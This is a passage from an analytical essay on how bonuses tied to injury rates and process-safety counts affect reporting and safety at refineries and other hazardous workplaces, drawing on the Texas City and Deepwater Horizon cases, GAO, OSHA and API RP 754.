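How a bonus is calculated also affects what people do. Holmström describes a salesperson who has already met a monthly target, or has no hope of meeting it, and saves the next sale for the following month. A bonus that rises by the same amount with every sale removes that motive. With an all-or-nothing prize for a year without injuries, a crew loses the whole prize at the first reported injury and then has no bonus left to protect. Under BP's refinery-wide plan, a single report would usually have changed the injury rate only slightly, and workers had no direct reason to hide a leak that hurt nobody. If they kept quiet about leaks, it was more likely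 because they feared blame or doubted that managers would act.

### What a falling count can mean

Decisions like these determine what managers see:

reported incidents = true incidents × share reported

A fall in reported incidents does not by itself show that a site has become safer. Suppose a site has 100 incidents in a year and workers report 60 percent of them, so managers see 60. The next year managers see 45. The site may be safer, with 75 incidents and the same share reported. It may be unchanged, with 100 incidents and 45 percent reported. Or it may be much more dangerous, with 150 incidents and 30 percent reported.

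To tell these cases apart, managers need a second source of information that people on the bonus don't control. Campbell pointed out that failures to record complaints to the police were hard to detect because no independent record of the complaints existed. In Texarkana, an education program paid teaching contractors according to students' gains on a test, and an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had taught the answers to specific questions. Campbell wanted to build such checks into any system that uses numbers to judge people.

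### Why a clean year says little

Even with perfectly honest records, a company could not judge the risk of an explosion from one year's results. A plant with a 1-in-30 yearly risk of a major explosion gets through a year without one 96.7 percent of the time, compared with 99.7 percent for a plant ten times safer. Suppose an executive thinks a plant is equally likely to be either kind. After one clean year, the chance that it is the more dangerous kind is still 49 percent. After ten clean years it is 42 percent, and it takes almost a century of clean years to bring it below 5 percent.

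A bonus for a year without a major explosion is a correspondingly weak incentive. For the invented plant manager in the previous section, $8,000 a year depended on the injury rate. If it depended instead on avoiding a major explosion, making the plant ten times safer would raise the manager's chance of collecting it by 3 percentage points. That is worth an average of $240 a year, which is very little for what might be years of expensive repairs.

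Holmström explains that in the single-task theory, the best contract pays more for results that are more likely when people work hard and less for results that are more likely when they don't. By this logic, a clean year deserves almost no reward, because it is only about 3 percent more likely at the safer plant. An explosion should bring a very large penalty, because it is ten times as likely at the dangerous plant. But no employee could pay a penalty on the scale of a $1.5 billion accident.

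Holmström favors making executives wait longer before they can cash in their share options, so that later information can affect their pay. A delay helps only partly when disasters are rare. A manager who ran the dangerous plant and had to wait five years for a bonus would still collect it 84 percent of the time.

### Unpaid work gets neglected too

Removing a bad bonus does not get the neglected work done. People on fixed salaries also neglect unmeasured work, especially when it is tedious and its benefits are remote. The case for paying no bonus depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that workers will do a useful amount of work without one. The evidence from Texas City is mixed. The backlog of overdue relief valves shrank while nobody's bonus depended on it, but the closure rate for safety fixes fell after BP took it out of the bonus formula.

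The objection is stronger when other bonuses stay in place. If BP had removed the injury rate from its plan and left the weight on costs unchanged, managers would have had even less financial reason to spend money on safety of either kind. Holmström's most general lesson is that an employer should consider all of a person's tasks and incentives together. A poor safety measure may be worth paying for if the company is unwilling to reduce its rewards for output and savings.

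Pay is only one way to direct people's work. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a reply to Kerr, criticizes accounting research for treating measurement and reward as enough to produce the desired behavior. Employers can also set rules, assign duties and design jobs. For example, a rule against restarting a unit with an overdue inspection works if someone enforces it, even if no bonus depends on inspections.

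Holmstrom and Milgrom propose putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A refinery could pay a production crew for output and keep its inspectors on fixed salaries. This is harder when the tasks can't be separated. An operator who starts up a unit too fast raises production and strains the equipment at the same time.

### Where incentive pay works well

Incentive pay works best when the measure covers nearly everything the employer wants, or when the employer can check the rest some other way. Manufacturers that pay by the piece often monitor quality closely for this reason. It also helps if the paid and unpaid tasks make each other easier, and if people can't easily alter the record.

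Strong incentives are safer, too, when the person who earns them also bears the long-term consequences. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees paid the company at most 10 percent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus tied to sales or profit. A franchisee who lets the restaurant run down bears part of the loss in its value. They also cite research on electronics firms, which were more likely to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents on commission when individual sales were hard to measure. Both patterns fit the model, but neither shows whether arranging pay this way improves results.

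A refinery technician paid for testing relief valves comes fairly close to meeting these conditions if a colleague with no stake in the bonus retests a random sample. The technician controls the work, and the retests have a real chance of catching a false entry. A plant manager paid for a low injury rate is much further from meeting them, because the measure leaves out explosions and depends on what other people choose to report.

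## What safety bonuses did in other workplaces

Like BP at Texas City, many American employers rewarded low injury counts, and many kinds of workplaces left a large share of injuries unrecorded. Researchers have had more trouble showing that the rewards caused injuries to go unrecorded. So far they have linked workers' failure to report injuries more clearly to punishment than to rewards.

### How common the bonuses were

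The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. For its report *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), GAO surveyed a representative sample of US manufacturing sites with more than ten workers. It estimated that in 2010, 22 percent of all such sites, or about 34,000, had "rate-based" programs, which reward workers for low rates of reported injuries. About 14 percent had "behavior-based" programs, which reward particular actions, such as suggesting a safety improvement or wearing protective gear. Some sites had both.

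GAO estimated that 45 percent of sites with at least 250 workers used rate-based rewards, compared with about 13 percent of sites with fewer than 50.

Most of these programs were cruder than BP's. Nearly three quarters of the sites with rate-based rewards gave them only if no injuries were reported. The prizes were often modest. Meals were about as common as cash, and many sites gave gift cards or similar items.

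Some of the pressure came from customers, who sometimes ask for a manufacturer's injury rate before they sign a contract. Among contract manufacturers that had received such a request, 38 percent had rate-based rewards, compared with 13 percent of those that had not. A low injury rate could win these firms business, so they had a reason to want one whether or not they paid their workers for it.

### How many injuries go unreported

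Researchers estimate how many injuries go unrecorded by comparing injury records with confidential surveys, medical records or insurance claims. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 US studies of whether workers told their managers about an injury or illness, or filed a claim for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injuries at work. Depending on the study, 20 to 91 percent of injured or ill workers had not done so.

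The range is so wide partly because the studies counted different things. The 91 percent comes from a study of 2,639 nursing home workers. It is the share of workers with low back pain in the previous three months who had not filed a claim. In another study, of 1,572 patient care workers, only 21 percent of those injured by needles or other sharp objects had not told a manager. Back pain may have several causes and may go away by itself, while a needle injury is sudden and can transmit a serious infection.

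Injury severity also matters. Two of the studies used a survey of 1,598 Michigan workers to measure how many people with work-related repetitive strain injuries did not file a claim.

| Condition | Not claimed, 2000 study | Not claimed, 2003 study |
|---|---|---|
| Any work-related strain injury | 74% | 68% |
| Injury with lost work time | – | 45% |
| Injury with more than seven days off in a row | 25% | 27% |

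Workers were much more likely to file claims for serious injuries than for minor ones, which fits the idea that people hide injuries that are easy to hide. But about a quarter of those who missed more than a week of work did not file a claim.

For an injury to appear in an employer's OSHA log, the worker has to report it and the employer has to record it. Galizzi, Miesmaa and colleagues studied both steps at four health care facilities. Workers reported 63 percent of their serious injuries, and the OSHA logs accounted for only a third of the workers' compensation records. Some of the missing entries may be legitimate omissions, since workers' compensation can pay for first aid that employers don't have to log.

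Construction injuries are also underreported. *Injury underreporting among small establishments in the construction industry* (Dong, Fujimoto, Ringen and colleagues, 2011) compared 15 years of data from five national sources. In small construction firms, the government's injury survey captured only about 60 percent of severe injuries among white workers and 25 percent among Hispanic workers.

*Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013) describes the construction of Denver International Airport, which involved 433 companies. Injury rates calculated from compensation claims there were twice the published rate for construction in the area. The claims cost only 11 percent more than insurers expected for such work in Colorado, so most of the extra injuries were probably minor ones that other sites had not recorded. The airport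 may also have been a more dangerous project than most.

At the second project, a semiconductor factory with about 2,400 construction workers, Tahira Probst and two co-authors compared OSHA logs with records from the factory owner's insurance program. They also measured each contractor's safety climate, meaning how much priority its employees thought it gave to safety. Contractors with a poor climate left 81 percent of eligible injuries off their logs, and those with a good one left off 47 percent, according to figures cited in *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a survey at a Korean company. If two such contractors had the same number of real injuries, the one with the poor climate would log just over a third as many as the other, so a bonus for low recorded rates would go to the contractor with the worse safety climate.

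According to the trade magazine ISHN, GAO had also found in 2009 that over a third of the health practitioners it surveyed had been pressured to undertreat an injury so that it would not have to be recorded. The pressure came from workers as well as employers.

Work injuries also go unreported outside the United States. An official register in Sweden missed 27 percent of work injuries in 2013, according to an estimate cited in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden*. The estimate left out private companies with 50 or fewer employees, which tend to report less.

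### Whether rewards keep workers quiet

These gaps don't show how bonuses affect reporting, because injuries go unreported at workplaces with and without bonuses. *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (Pransky, Snyder, Dembe and colleagues, 1999) examined the connection directly, using a survey of 110 workers and several managers and safety staff at each of three industrial facilities. Fewer than 5 percent of the workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30 percent had lost work time or had their duties restricted because of one.

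Managers at these plants wanted to reach a goal of no reported injuries, and some misunderstood which cases they had to record. The researchers concluded that safety incentives appeared to have an "indirect, but significant negative influence" on reporting. This influence seems to have come at least partly through managers. Workers mentioned fear of reprisal, the belief that pain was a normal part of the job, and managers who had ignored earlier reports as reasons for not reporting. The study could not separate these causes because it had no comparison with similar plants without incentives or with figures from before the incentives began. Pransky and colleagues said that such a comparison was still needed.

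Thirteen years later there was still little evidence. GAO searched research published between 2001 and 2011 and found 26 sound US studies of incentives, other safety policies or safety culture. Six dealt with incentives. Only two of those examined whether incentives affected injury reporting, and neither found an effect.

GAO's finding of "no relationship" between rate-based bonuses and injury reporting is weaker than it sounds because it rests on one survey of nurses' impressions. The survey asked nurses in two states how often people at their workplaces reported injuries, and they may have misremembered or not known. The other of the two studies examined only rewards for safe behavior.

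GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and industry officials. Several thought that rate-based rewards could discourage reporting, especially when injuries are minor, the prize is large and the whole team would lose it. Some pointed out that researchers rarely get access to workers' medical records, which would help them identify workers who hadn't reported injuries.

The most detailed later survey is in *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (2013). Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues gave an anonymous questionnaire to apprentices at training schools in and around Chicago and St. Louis, and 1,020 responded, 85 percent of those approached. The apprentices described the rewards and penalties at their current site and estimated how often workers there reported injuries.

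| Practice at the current site | Reporting compared with sites without it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards to individuals for no injury | 23% more common | 4% to 46% more |
| Rewards to groups for few injuries | 26% more common | 3% to 53% more |
| Rewards to supervisors for few injuries | No difference | 25% less to 33% more |
| Discipline, or threats of it, for getting hurt | 49% less common | 22% to 66% less |

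Here "reporting" means the apprentice said workers at the site reported injuries always or most of the time. Overall, fewer than half of the apprentices said this, and 31 percent said workers rarely or never reported injuries.

Injury reporting may have been more common on sites with prizes because well-organized contractors both hand out prizes and keep careful records. That seems likelier than a prize for having no injuries making people report more of them. Sites with prizes also tended to have safety coaching, and reporting was more common on sites with coaching too. The survey had too few apprentices under each combination of practices to separate their effects. Lipscomb and colleagues warned against reading the weak associations as proof that incentives have no effect on reporting.

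Some of the apprentices' answers do suggest that prizes discouraged reporting. One described the message on a site as "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days," but another thought prizes were the only thing that worked. Of the 150 who knew of coworkers using private health insurance for a work injury, 37 percent gave the risk of discipline or lost prizes as a reason, while 64 percent said employers look badly on people who file compensation claims or may lay them off.

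Moore and colleagues mailed a survey about unreported injuries to 614 construction workers in a Northwest union and got 135 replies. Thirty-six respondents, or 27 percent, said they had at some time failed to report an injury. They could choose any number of reasons from a list of 21. Twenty-six said the injury was small, nine feared that contractors would not hire them again, and five wanted the safety incentive for no lost work time. Only one worried that reporting would make coworkers lose their incentives.

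Five out of 36 may understate the influence of incentive programs, because the survey did not establish how many of the 36 had ever worked under one. About a third of the apprentice carpenters had at some time been offered a reward for having no injury. If the same share applied here, only about 12 of the 36 could have lost such a reward, and five would be about 40 percent of that group. These numbers are too small to rely on, and the response rate was only 22 percent, so the people who replied may not be typical.

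The evidence about punishment is more consistent. Apprentices on sites that disciplined injured workers were also less than half as likely to feel they could report an injury without worrying about their jobs. GAO cited a study of a large retail chain that found evidence that drug tests after accidents may discourage workers from reporting minor injuries. Probst (2015) surveyed 1,238 employees in 33 organizations and found that the way supervisors enforced safety predicted how many accidents went unreported.

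Losing a bonus can be a punishment. A worker who expects a $500 year-end bonus and loses it after reporting a cut may feel much the same as one who has paid a $500 fine. Discipline may still differ from a lost bonus because it can threaten the worker's job, while most of the prizes in GAO's survey were meals, gift cards or limited sums of cash.

### Where injuries fell

Some employers reported fewer injuries after they introduced incentives. *The Long-Term Effects of a Token Economy on Safety Performance* (Fox, Hopkins and Anger, 1987) describes one of the strongest cases, at two dangerous open-pit mines. Employees earned trading stamps, which they could exchange for goods, for working without a lost-time injury (one that keeps a worker off the job) and for belonging to a group in which nobody else had one. They could also earn stamps for avoiding damage to equipment, making a safety suggestion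 that the mine adopted, or preventing an accident.

Workers lost stamps if they or others in their group got hurt, damaged equipment or failed to report an accident. After the program began, lost-time injuries, days lost and the cost of accidents all fell substantially. The savings far exceeded the cost of the stamps, and Fox and colleagues found that the improvements lasted for several years.

Several things make it less likely that workers simply reported fewer injuries. The penalty for not reporting gave them a reason to report, although it worked only if managers were likely to find out. A long absence is harder to hide than a cut, and broken equipment is harder still. But managers can avoid recording a lost-time injury by putting the worker on light duty, and compensation costs fall when people don't file claims. The program also combined rewards for low injury counts with rewards for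 suggestions and prevention, so we can't tell from the results whether the rewards for low injury counts helped.

A construction project at a Colorado university similarly rewarded workers and supervisors for having few injuries but penalized them for not reporting injuries. Managers provided a lot of training and tried to remove hazards instead of relying on workers to avoid them. Lipscomb and colleagues noted that the site recorded quite high rates of minor events and very few serious injuries. Concealment would usually produce the opposite pattern, because minor injuries are the easiest to hide.

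The same comparison can help in judging other programs. Suppose a site records 40 minor injuries and 8 serious ones in the year before a bonus begins. If it records 20 and 4 the next year, the site may well have become safer. If it records 20 and 8, workers may simply have stopped mentioning the minor ones. (A real site would need several years of figures, because a handful of serious injuries can vary by chance.)

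*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a large review by Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), includes an insurance incentive for farms. Claims fell after it was introduced, but injuries that kept people off work for 30 days or more did not. That pattern is suspicious because farmers may have stopped claiming for small injuries, though they may instead have found small injuries easier to prevent. The review also includes an incentive at a transport company that did have an effect.

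Three of GAO's six studies found lower injury rates, but none of the three measured how the programs affected reporting. Two of them combined rate-based and behavior-based rewards, so we can't tell which type helped. The third, by Hinze, separated the two types and found lower injury rates with rewards for safe behavior but no effect from rewards for low injury rates. If rate-based rewards had led many workers to hide injuries, the recorded rate should have fallen, so Hinze's result is mild evidence against widespread concealment. It is also evidence against the claim that rate-based rewards reduce injuries, which is the usual reason for offering them.

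Rewards for safe conduct don't directly penalize reporting, but they too have limits. *Evaluating the effects of safety incentives on worker safety behavior control* summarizes earlier research which found that money changes workers' behavior more than other rewards do, but that its effect shrinks steadily over time.

Employers also have better options than changing behavior. Dyreborg and colleagues reviewed 100 studies, 16 of them randomized trials, covering 120 attempts to prevent accidents. They found that engineering changes, such as machine guards, reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when the protection worked automatically. The evidence on incentives was limited. A company that spends its safety budget on prizes may therefore be giving up a more effective measure, even if every worker reports honestly.

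### Deepwater Horizon

Most of this research concerns personal safety. The Deepwater Horizon disaster showed that a company could still pay safety bonuses for a year in which it had a catastrophic process safety failure. On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people on the drilling rig, which BP had hired from Transocean.

Managers from both companies had flown to the rig that day, partly to praise the crew for having no lost-time incidents. Insurance Journal described the visit in a 2012 article on the CSB's early findings. A CSB investigator saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City, where contractors had returned to their trailers shortly before the explosion, after a lunch celebrating their injury record.

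According to the CSB, Transocean measured safety mainly by total recordable injuries and a "Total Potential Severity Rate". Judging by its name, the second measure was meant to reflect how bad incidents could have been. After the disaster, the company gave itself a score of zero on recordable injuries, but its score on potential severity still qualified top managers for safety bonuses. In its proxy statement to shareholders, Transocean called 2010 the best year for safety in its history. After public criticism, senior executives said in April 2011 that they would donate their safety bonuses to a memorial fund for the victims' families.

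Measuring potential severity evidently did not prevent a payout after 11 deaths, even though it seems to address the faults of BP's injury rate. Averaging may be one reason. If a company with many rigs adds up severity and divides by everyone's working hours, a disaster on one rig can be offset by a year with few incidents on the others. A bonus plan can avoid this by cancelling the whole safety payment after a fatal accident.

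Transocean's other safety work before the blowout also emphasized personal safety. A 2004 assessment of major accident risks on the rig produced 27 recommendations. Almost all of them concerned personal safety, and none dealt with a blowout. The document that coordinated BP's and Transocean's safety rules covered only six topics, such as the height at which workers needed protection against falls.

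The companies also had warnings from the kind of event that an injury count includes only if someone is hurt. In December 2009, the crew of another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, reacted late when oil and gas began flowing into a well. Mud and hydrocarbons reached the rig floor but did not ignite. Transocean wrote up the lessons but did not communicate them effectively outside the North Sea. About a month before the Macondo blowout, the Deepwater Horizon's crew was slow to respond to a similar influx. BP investigated, but the CSB found no sign that Transocean made changes as a result.

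None of this proves that safety bonuses contributed to the blowout. The same narrow idea of safety also appeared outside the bonus formula. Regulators, who paid no bonuses, had relied on personal safety figures too. BP was a finalist for a safety award from the federal agency that oversaw offshore drilling, and BP and Transocean had together received 15 such awards.

### OSHA's changing position

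OSHA had its own reasons to worry about hidden injuries, since it uses employers' records to choose which sites to inspect. It first tried to address the problem in 2000, in a rule on injuries from repetitive or awkward work. One provision required employers to make sure their policies did not discourage workers from reporting these injuries. Congress overturned the rule in 2001.

In June 2011 OSHA barred companies in its Voluntary Protection Programs from rewarding workers for low injury rates. The programs exempt employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections. Officials in one region estimated that almost 20 percent of their participants were breaking the new policy.

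The policy was somewhat inconsistent because OSHA prohibited employers from rewarding workers for low injury rates but rewarded employers for them. To stay in the program, a site also had to keep its average injury rate below the published average for its industry in at least one of the three most recent years.

OSHA's guidance for these companies recommended rewards for taking part in safety work. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists OSHA's examples, including T-shirts for safety committee members, modest prizes for suggestions, and a party when everyone has completed safety training.

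On March 12, 2012, OSHA extended its warning to employers in general in a memo to its regional administrators. The memo said that rewarding workers for few or no injuries might violate the rules against retaliation and the duty to keep accurate records, according to *Employer Safety Incentive Programs Might be Unlawful*, a summary by the law firm Bracewell. OSHA also objected in the memo to disciplining people for getting hurt. OSHA's head, David Michaels, criticized "parties and prizes for not reporting injuries" and disapproved of bonuses for managers who drive injury rates down, according to the lawyers Downs and Conn.

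The warning was hard to enforce. GAO noted that a worker who lost a bonus for reporting an injury had to complain within 30 days and had no guarantee of anonymity, and that OSHA might not consider a small prize worth a court case. GAO also found that OSHA's manual for inspectors did not mention incentive programs, and OSHA agreed to fix this.

In 2016 OSHA issued a rule that explicitly prohibited employers from retaliating against workers for reporting injuries and let the agency act without a worker's complaint. In explaining the rule, OSHA said that denying someone a bonus because of a reported injury could be a violation. Many employers concluded that bonuses based on injury rates had become too legally risky to offer.

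OSHA took a more permissive view in an October 2018 memo, which allowed employers to use rate-based rewards, and even to withhold a bonus after a reported injury, if they took adequate steps to ensure that workers felt free to report. The agency warned that telling workers they would not face retaliation might not be enough, particularly when the reward was large. It suggested that employers also reward workers for identifying hazards, train them in their right to report, and find a way to check whether they were willing to do so.

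## How industry changed its measures and its bonuses

After the explosion, the oil industry agreed on a standard way to count leaks and fires, and BP eventually used that count to help set its executives' bonuses. Other proposals would change who checks the numbers, how long people wait for their bonuses, or whether they get a safety bonus.

### What the Baker Panel recommended

The Baker Panel supported paying people for safety. It wanted BP to hold them accountable against "meaningful performance metrics", rewarding good results and imposing repercussions for poor ones. It also wanted BP to include process safety goals in the performance contracts and discretionary pay of refinery managers, supervisors and workers. A "significant portion" of managers' and supervisors' total compensation would depend on meeting these goals, as would a significant portion of the Variable Pay Plan for everyone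 else. Process safety would also count heavily in promotions.

The panel didn't put a number on "significant", but for managers it meant a share of total pay, not just of the bonus. For the invented plant manager with a $200,000 salary and an $80,000 bonus, tying a tenth of total pay to process safety would make $28,000 depend on it, compared with the $8,000 that had depended on the injury rate.

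Major accidents are too rare to serve as the measure, so the panel proposed judging refineries on leading and lagging indicators and on whether they closed gaps in their safety practices on schedule. It gave BP six months to adopt a reasonable set of indicators, because a long search for a perfect set would probably do more harm than good. As a stopgap it designed a process incident index. Each fire, damaging explosion, hazardous release or serious injury from a process adds one point, and each death adds ten:

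process incident index = (points × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

In the panel's example, a plant with 400 employees has ten fires, nine releases, three injuries and one death in a year. That makes 32 points and an index of 8.0.

The index corrected two faults of the injury rate by ignoring ordinary falls and giving a death more weight than a cut. But it also counted fires of any size, down to a short circuit in a 120-volt switch. An operator can put out a small fire and tell nobody, so a bonus based on the index would have given people a new reason to hide small fires.

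The panel's other recommendations would have limited this problem. It wanted workers to be able to report most unsafe acts without fear of punishment. Audit teams from outside BP would periodically examine each refinery, and people independent of the refinery would check that agreed fixes reported as complete had actually been made. The panel also wanted plant managers to stay longer, so that fewer could leave problems such as a worn pipe to their successors.

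These proposals partly conflict, because a supervisor who loses pay when incidents rise has a reason to discourage the reports that workers are supposed to feel free to make. BP could reduce the conflict by penalizing supervisors for failing to fix hazards they knew about rather than for the number of incidents their crews reported.

### Pay and dismissals after the explosion

The chief executive's bonus for 2005 was 40 percent smaller than the previous year's, although BP had its best financial results ever. BP did not tell the panel why. The panel inferred that the board had imposed a significant penalty, at least partly because of the explosion.

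Senior executives in refining and marketing received bonuses that averaged 13 percent less than those of their peers in BP's other two divisions. BP did not disclose what they would have earned without the accident, and the panel could not conclude that the company had truly held them accountable.

BP dismissed three hourly workers and three low-level supervisors at the refinery. It put the plant manager on paid leave, which lasted at least until the end of 2006. The panel understood that BP had not disciplined anyone else in the refinery's management, although an investigation was still under way.

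The only people the panel knew to have lost their jobs were among those with the least control over budgets and maintenance. The dismissals may also have discouraged reporting, since a worker who sees operators fired after an accident has a reason to hide a smaller mistake. The chief executive's penalty was large, but the board decided on it after the accident. An executive who can't predict such a penalty is less likely to consider it when setting a maintenance budget.

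By the time the panel reported in January 2007, BP was adding process safety measures to its refining contracts and bonus plans. In March the CSB recommended that BP's senior executives use such indicators. According to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013), BP replied that it tracked fires, leaks, overdue inspections and several other measures and published them in a quarterly report that refinery leaders and a safety committee reviewed. The CSB accepted this and closed the recommendation in January 2013. It relied on BP's own description and did not say in its summary whether the numbers had changed any executive's decisions.

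### A standard count of leaks and fires

Many process safety specialists thought BP's problems were common. *The impact of the BP Baker report* (Rodríguez, Payne and colleagues, 2011) surveyed subscribers to a process safety mailing list two years after the report came out. Of the 331 who had read at least some of the report, 63 percent thought that at least three quarters of its findings applied to other plants. The same share said they had already been well aware of the difference between personal and process safety. Only 384 of 5,106 subscribers responded, and they were probably more interested in the subject than most people in the industry.

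These specialists had no common measure for comparing plants. In March 2007 the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main US trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop one together. The union and two other labor organizations withdrew from the drafting committee in August 2009, according to slides that Keim, an API representative, presented to the CSB. API published the standard, Recommended Practice 754, in 2010.

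The CSB did not close its recommendation until October 2022, after API had issued a third edition. In its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), the CSB approved of the indicators but noted that the committee had lacked regulators, environmental groups, community leaders and other outsiders the board had wanted. Companies that would have to report the numbers therefore had a large part in deciding what to count.

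The current edition, API's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021), sorts indicators into four tiers.

| Tier | What it covers | Who defines it | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | API | Public reporting |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | API | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve having to open | Each company | Internal |
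| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems, such as overdue inspections | Each company | Internal |

The first two tiers are lagging indicators, and the fourth consists of leading ones. A release is any unplanned or uncontrolled escape of material from the equipment meant to hold it. Under API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022), a release is Tier 1 if it kills an employee or contractor or injures one badly enough to miss work, sends a member of the public to the hospital, leads officials to order an evacuation, or causes a fire or explosion with at least $100,000 of direct damage. A release qualifies for Tier 2 if it causes a recordable injury or at least $2,500 of fire damage.

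A release that does none of these things still qualifies if it is large enough. For a flammable gas outdoors, the threshold is 500 kilograms within an hour for Tier 1 and 50 kilograms for Tier 2. Indoors, where gas collects, the thresholds are 50 and 25 kilograms. The table applies these rules to invented propane leaks that don't catch fire.

| Propane leak | Classification |
|---|---|
| 600 kg outdoors within an hour | Tier 1 |
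| 120 kg outdoors within an hour | Tier 2 |
| 120 kg indoors within an hour | Tier 1 |
| 40 kg outdoors within an hour | Neither |
| 45 kg an hour outdoors for ten hours | Neither |
| 40 kg outdoors, and an injured worker misses the next day | Tier 1 |

Companies divide the number of events by hours worked, as they do for injuries. The event count shares a fault with the injury rate, in that an explosion that kills 15 people counts as one Tier 1 event, the same as a leak that keeps one worker home for a day. API's third edition made it mandatory to weight Tier 1 events by severity, but the headline rate still counts them equally.

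### Have the rates fallen?

For 2025, API collected reports from 92 US refineries with 94 percent of the country's refining capacity. The refineries had 77 Tier 1 events (0.057 per 200,000 hours) and 182 Tier 2 events (0.136 per 200,000 hours). API calculates that its rolling averages have fallen by about a third since 2012, though they have leveled off in recent years.

Much of the Tier 1 decline came right after the first year of data, when the rate fell 39 percent between 2011 and 2012. That is very fast for real improvements in old refineries. More companies took part in 2012, and those already reporting may have been learning to apply the definitions. The latest five-year average is only 13 percent below the 2012 to 2016 average for Tier 1, and 21 percent below it for Tier 2. Even these comparisons are approximate, because API changed the thresholds in 2016, according to CCPS's *Process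 Safety Metrics*, an industry guide.

AFPM, a trade association of refiners and petrochemical makers, describes a larger improvement on its *Health & Safety* page, which credits the industries with halving their Tier 1 rates over the last decade. In AFPM's published refinery data, the rate fell 56 percent from 2011 to 2022 but only 31 percent from 2012 to 2022.

None of these figures separates companies that tied bonuses to the count from those that didn't, so they don't show whether the bonuses had any effect. They are weak evidence that the standard helped.

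API warns against drawing strong conclusions from year-to-year changes, because events are rare. The problem is worse for a single refinery. In 2025 the average refinery had 0.84 Tier 1 events. If events happen at random at that rate, a refinery whose safety never changes has a 43 percent chance of a year with none and about a 20 percent chance of a year with two or more. A yearly bonus based on a single refinery's Tier 1 count would therefore mostly reward luck.

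### Room for gaming

API's guide states that the purpose of the count is to improve performance, and its main text has no rules on using the numbers to set pay. Keim told the CSB that the release thresholds follow a United Nations system for classifying chemicals by the harm they can do. That is a sensible basis for comparing companies, but any threshold matters more once pay depends on it.

Someone usually has to estimate how much gas escaped. If the estimate is between 450 and 550 kilograms, a manager with a bonus at stake has a reason to settle on 490. Managers have similar discretion over the damage figure, because it excludes lost production, the cost of inspections and purely cosmetic damage. Companies may also choose between two hazard classifications that give slightly different results for some materials. API tells them to apply their choice consistently, which stops them from picking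 the more favorable system after each leak.

The injury criteria are another weak point. A small release that burns a worker is a Tier 1 event if the worker then misses a day, but a Tier 2 event if a doctor clears the worker for light duties the next morning. Managers can therefore improve process safety figures by putting injured workers on light duties, which is a familiar way of improving injury figures.

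Large events are much harder to disguise, since neighbors notice an evacuation and insurers notice a $10 million fire. Gaming is most likely near the thresholds, so a company could look for it there. If a refinery reports many leaks of 40 to 50 kilograms and hardly any of 50 to 60, someone should recheck the estimates. This check requires records of leaks too small to report, which a good Tier 3 program would keep.

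### What managers told Hopkins and Maslen

Andrew Hopkins and Sarah Maslen, sociologists at the Australian National University, examined how safety bonuses affect managers. Their book *Risky Rewards* (2015) draws on a study of eleven companies in hazardous industries. According to *Do incentives work?*, they interviewed and observed managers and read company documents in oil and gas, petrochemicals, pipelines and mining.

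In *Paying Bonuses for Safety*, Maslen and Hopkins (2014) argue that money influences managers' decisions about safety partly because they want more of it, and partly because they need approval, belonging and recognition as valuable contributors. These needs would explain how a very small bonus could still affect behavior, as the fall in Texas City's closure rate after 2003 suggests it might have.

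They conclude that if a company keeps using incentives for financial results, it must also use them for preventing major accidents. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies the same when a company won't reduce its other bonuses. But the study is based on interviews and observation in eleven companies, so it can show how managers think about bonuses, not whether bonuses prevent major accidents.

*Risky Rewards* also reports evidence that people "fudged" numbers to stay within the bonus range, according to Irwin and Colton's *Should health and safety performance be incentivised by a bonus?* (2021), a recruitment firm's summary of the book. Middle managers and the staff below them felt they had too little influence on a global company's results for the bonus to change their attitude to safety.

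One company had more success when it made safety a factor in the bonuses of its finance and commercial managers. The managers began to take safety seriously, and this affected the rest of the business. A participant explained that "if a finance person says that safety comes first, people believe it." This is only one company's experience, but the idea is promising because these managers control the money for repairs and have few chances to hide an injury or leak.

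### Other ways to reward safety

A company can pay for reports of near misses instead of penalizing incidents. This removes the reward for staying silent, but workers can fill a quota with trivial reports. A worker who needs two reports a month will find it easier to report a loose handrail twice than to admit to switching off an alarm. In the experience of Galloway, a safety consultant, rewards produce more reports but rarely better ones (*Incentives Increase Reporting, Not Quality of Data*, 2026). Galloway recommends first removing whatever discourages people from reporting, such as a burdensome form or no visible response.

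Rewarding the most useful reports would be better than paying for each one. Someone, ideally not the manager of the area concerned, would have to judge them and explain why a report about a blocked drain earned more than ten about untidy floors. Judging takes time, and workers may see it as favoritism. The plant could also no longer use the number of reports to measure its safety.

Basing managers' pay on audits avoids the problem of self-reporting if the auditors are independent. The Baker Panel wanted auditors to check what people did in the field as well as whether the right procedures existed on paper. A manager can still prepare for a scheduled visit, and a company that chooses and pays its auditors may get lenient ones. Unannounced visits and random samples of completed repairs would make both preparation and leniency harder.

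Deferring bonuses is meant to account for the years that can pass between neglect and disaster. In the version Irwin and Colton describe from *Risky Rewards*, the company would hold back part of its most senior people's bonuses for several years and pay it only if they met safety goals over that time. Reputability (2015), a blog about risks to companies' reputations, suggested that those with the most influence should wait longest, possibly until several years after they retire. The company would also have to define which accidents would make people forfeit the money, and how much they would lose.

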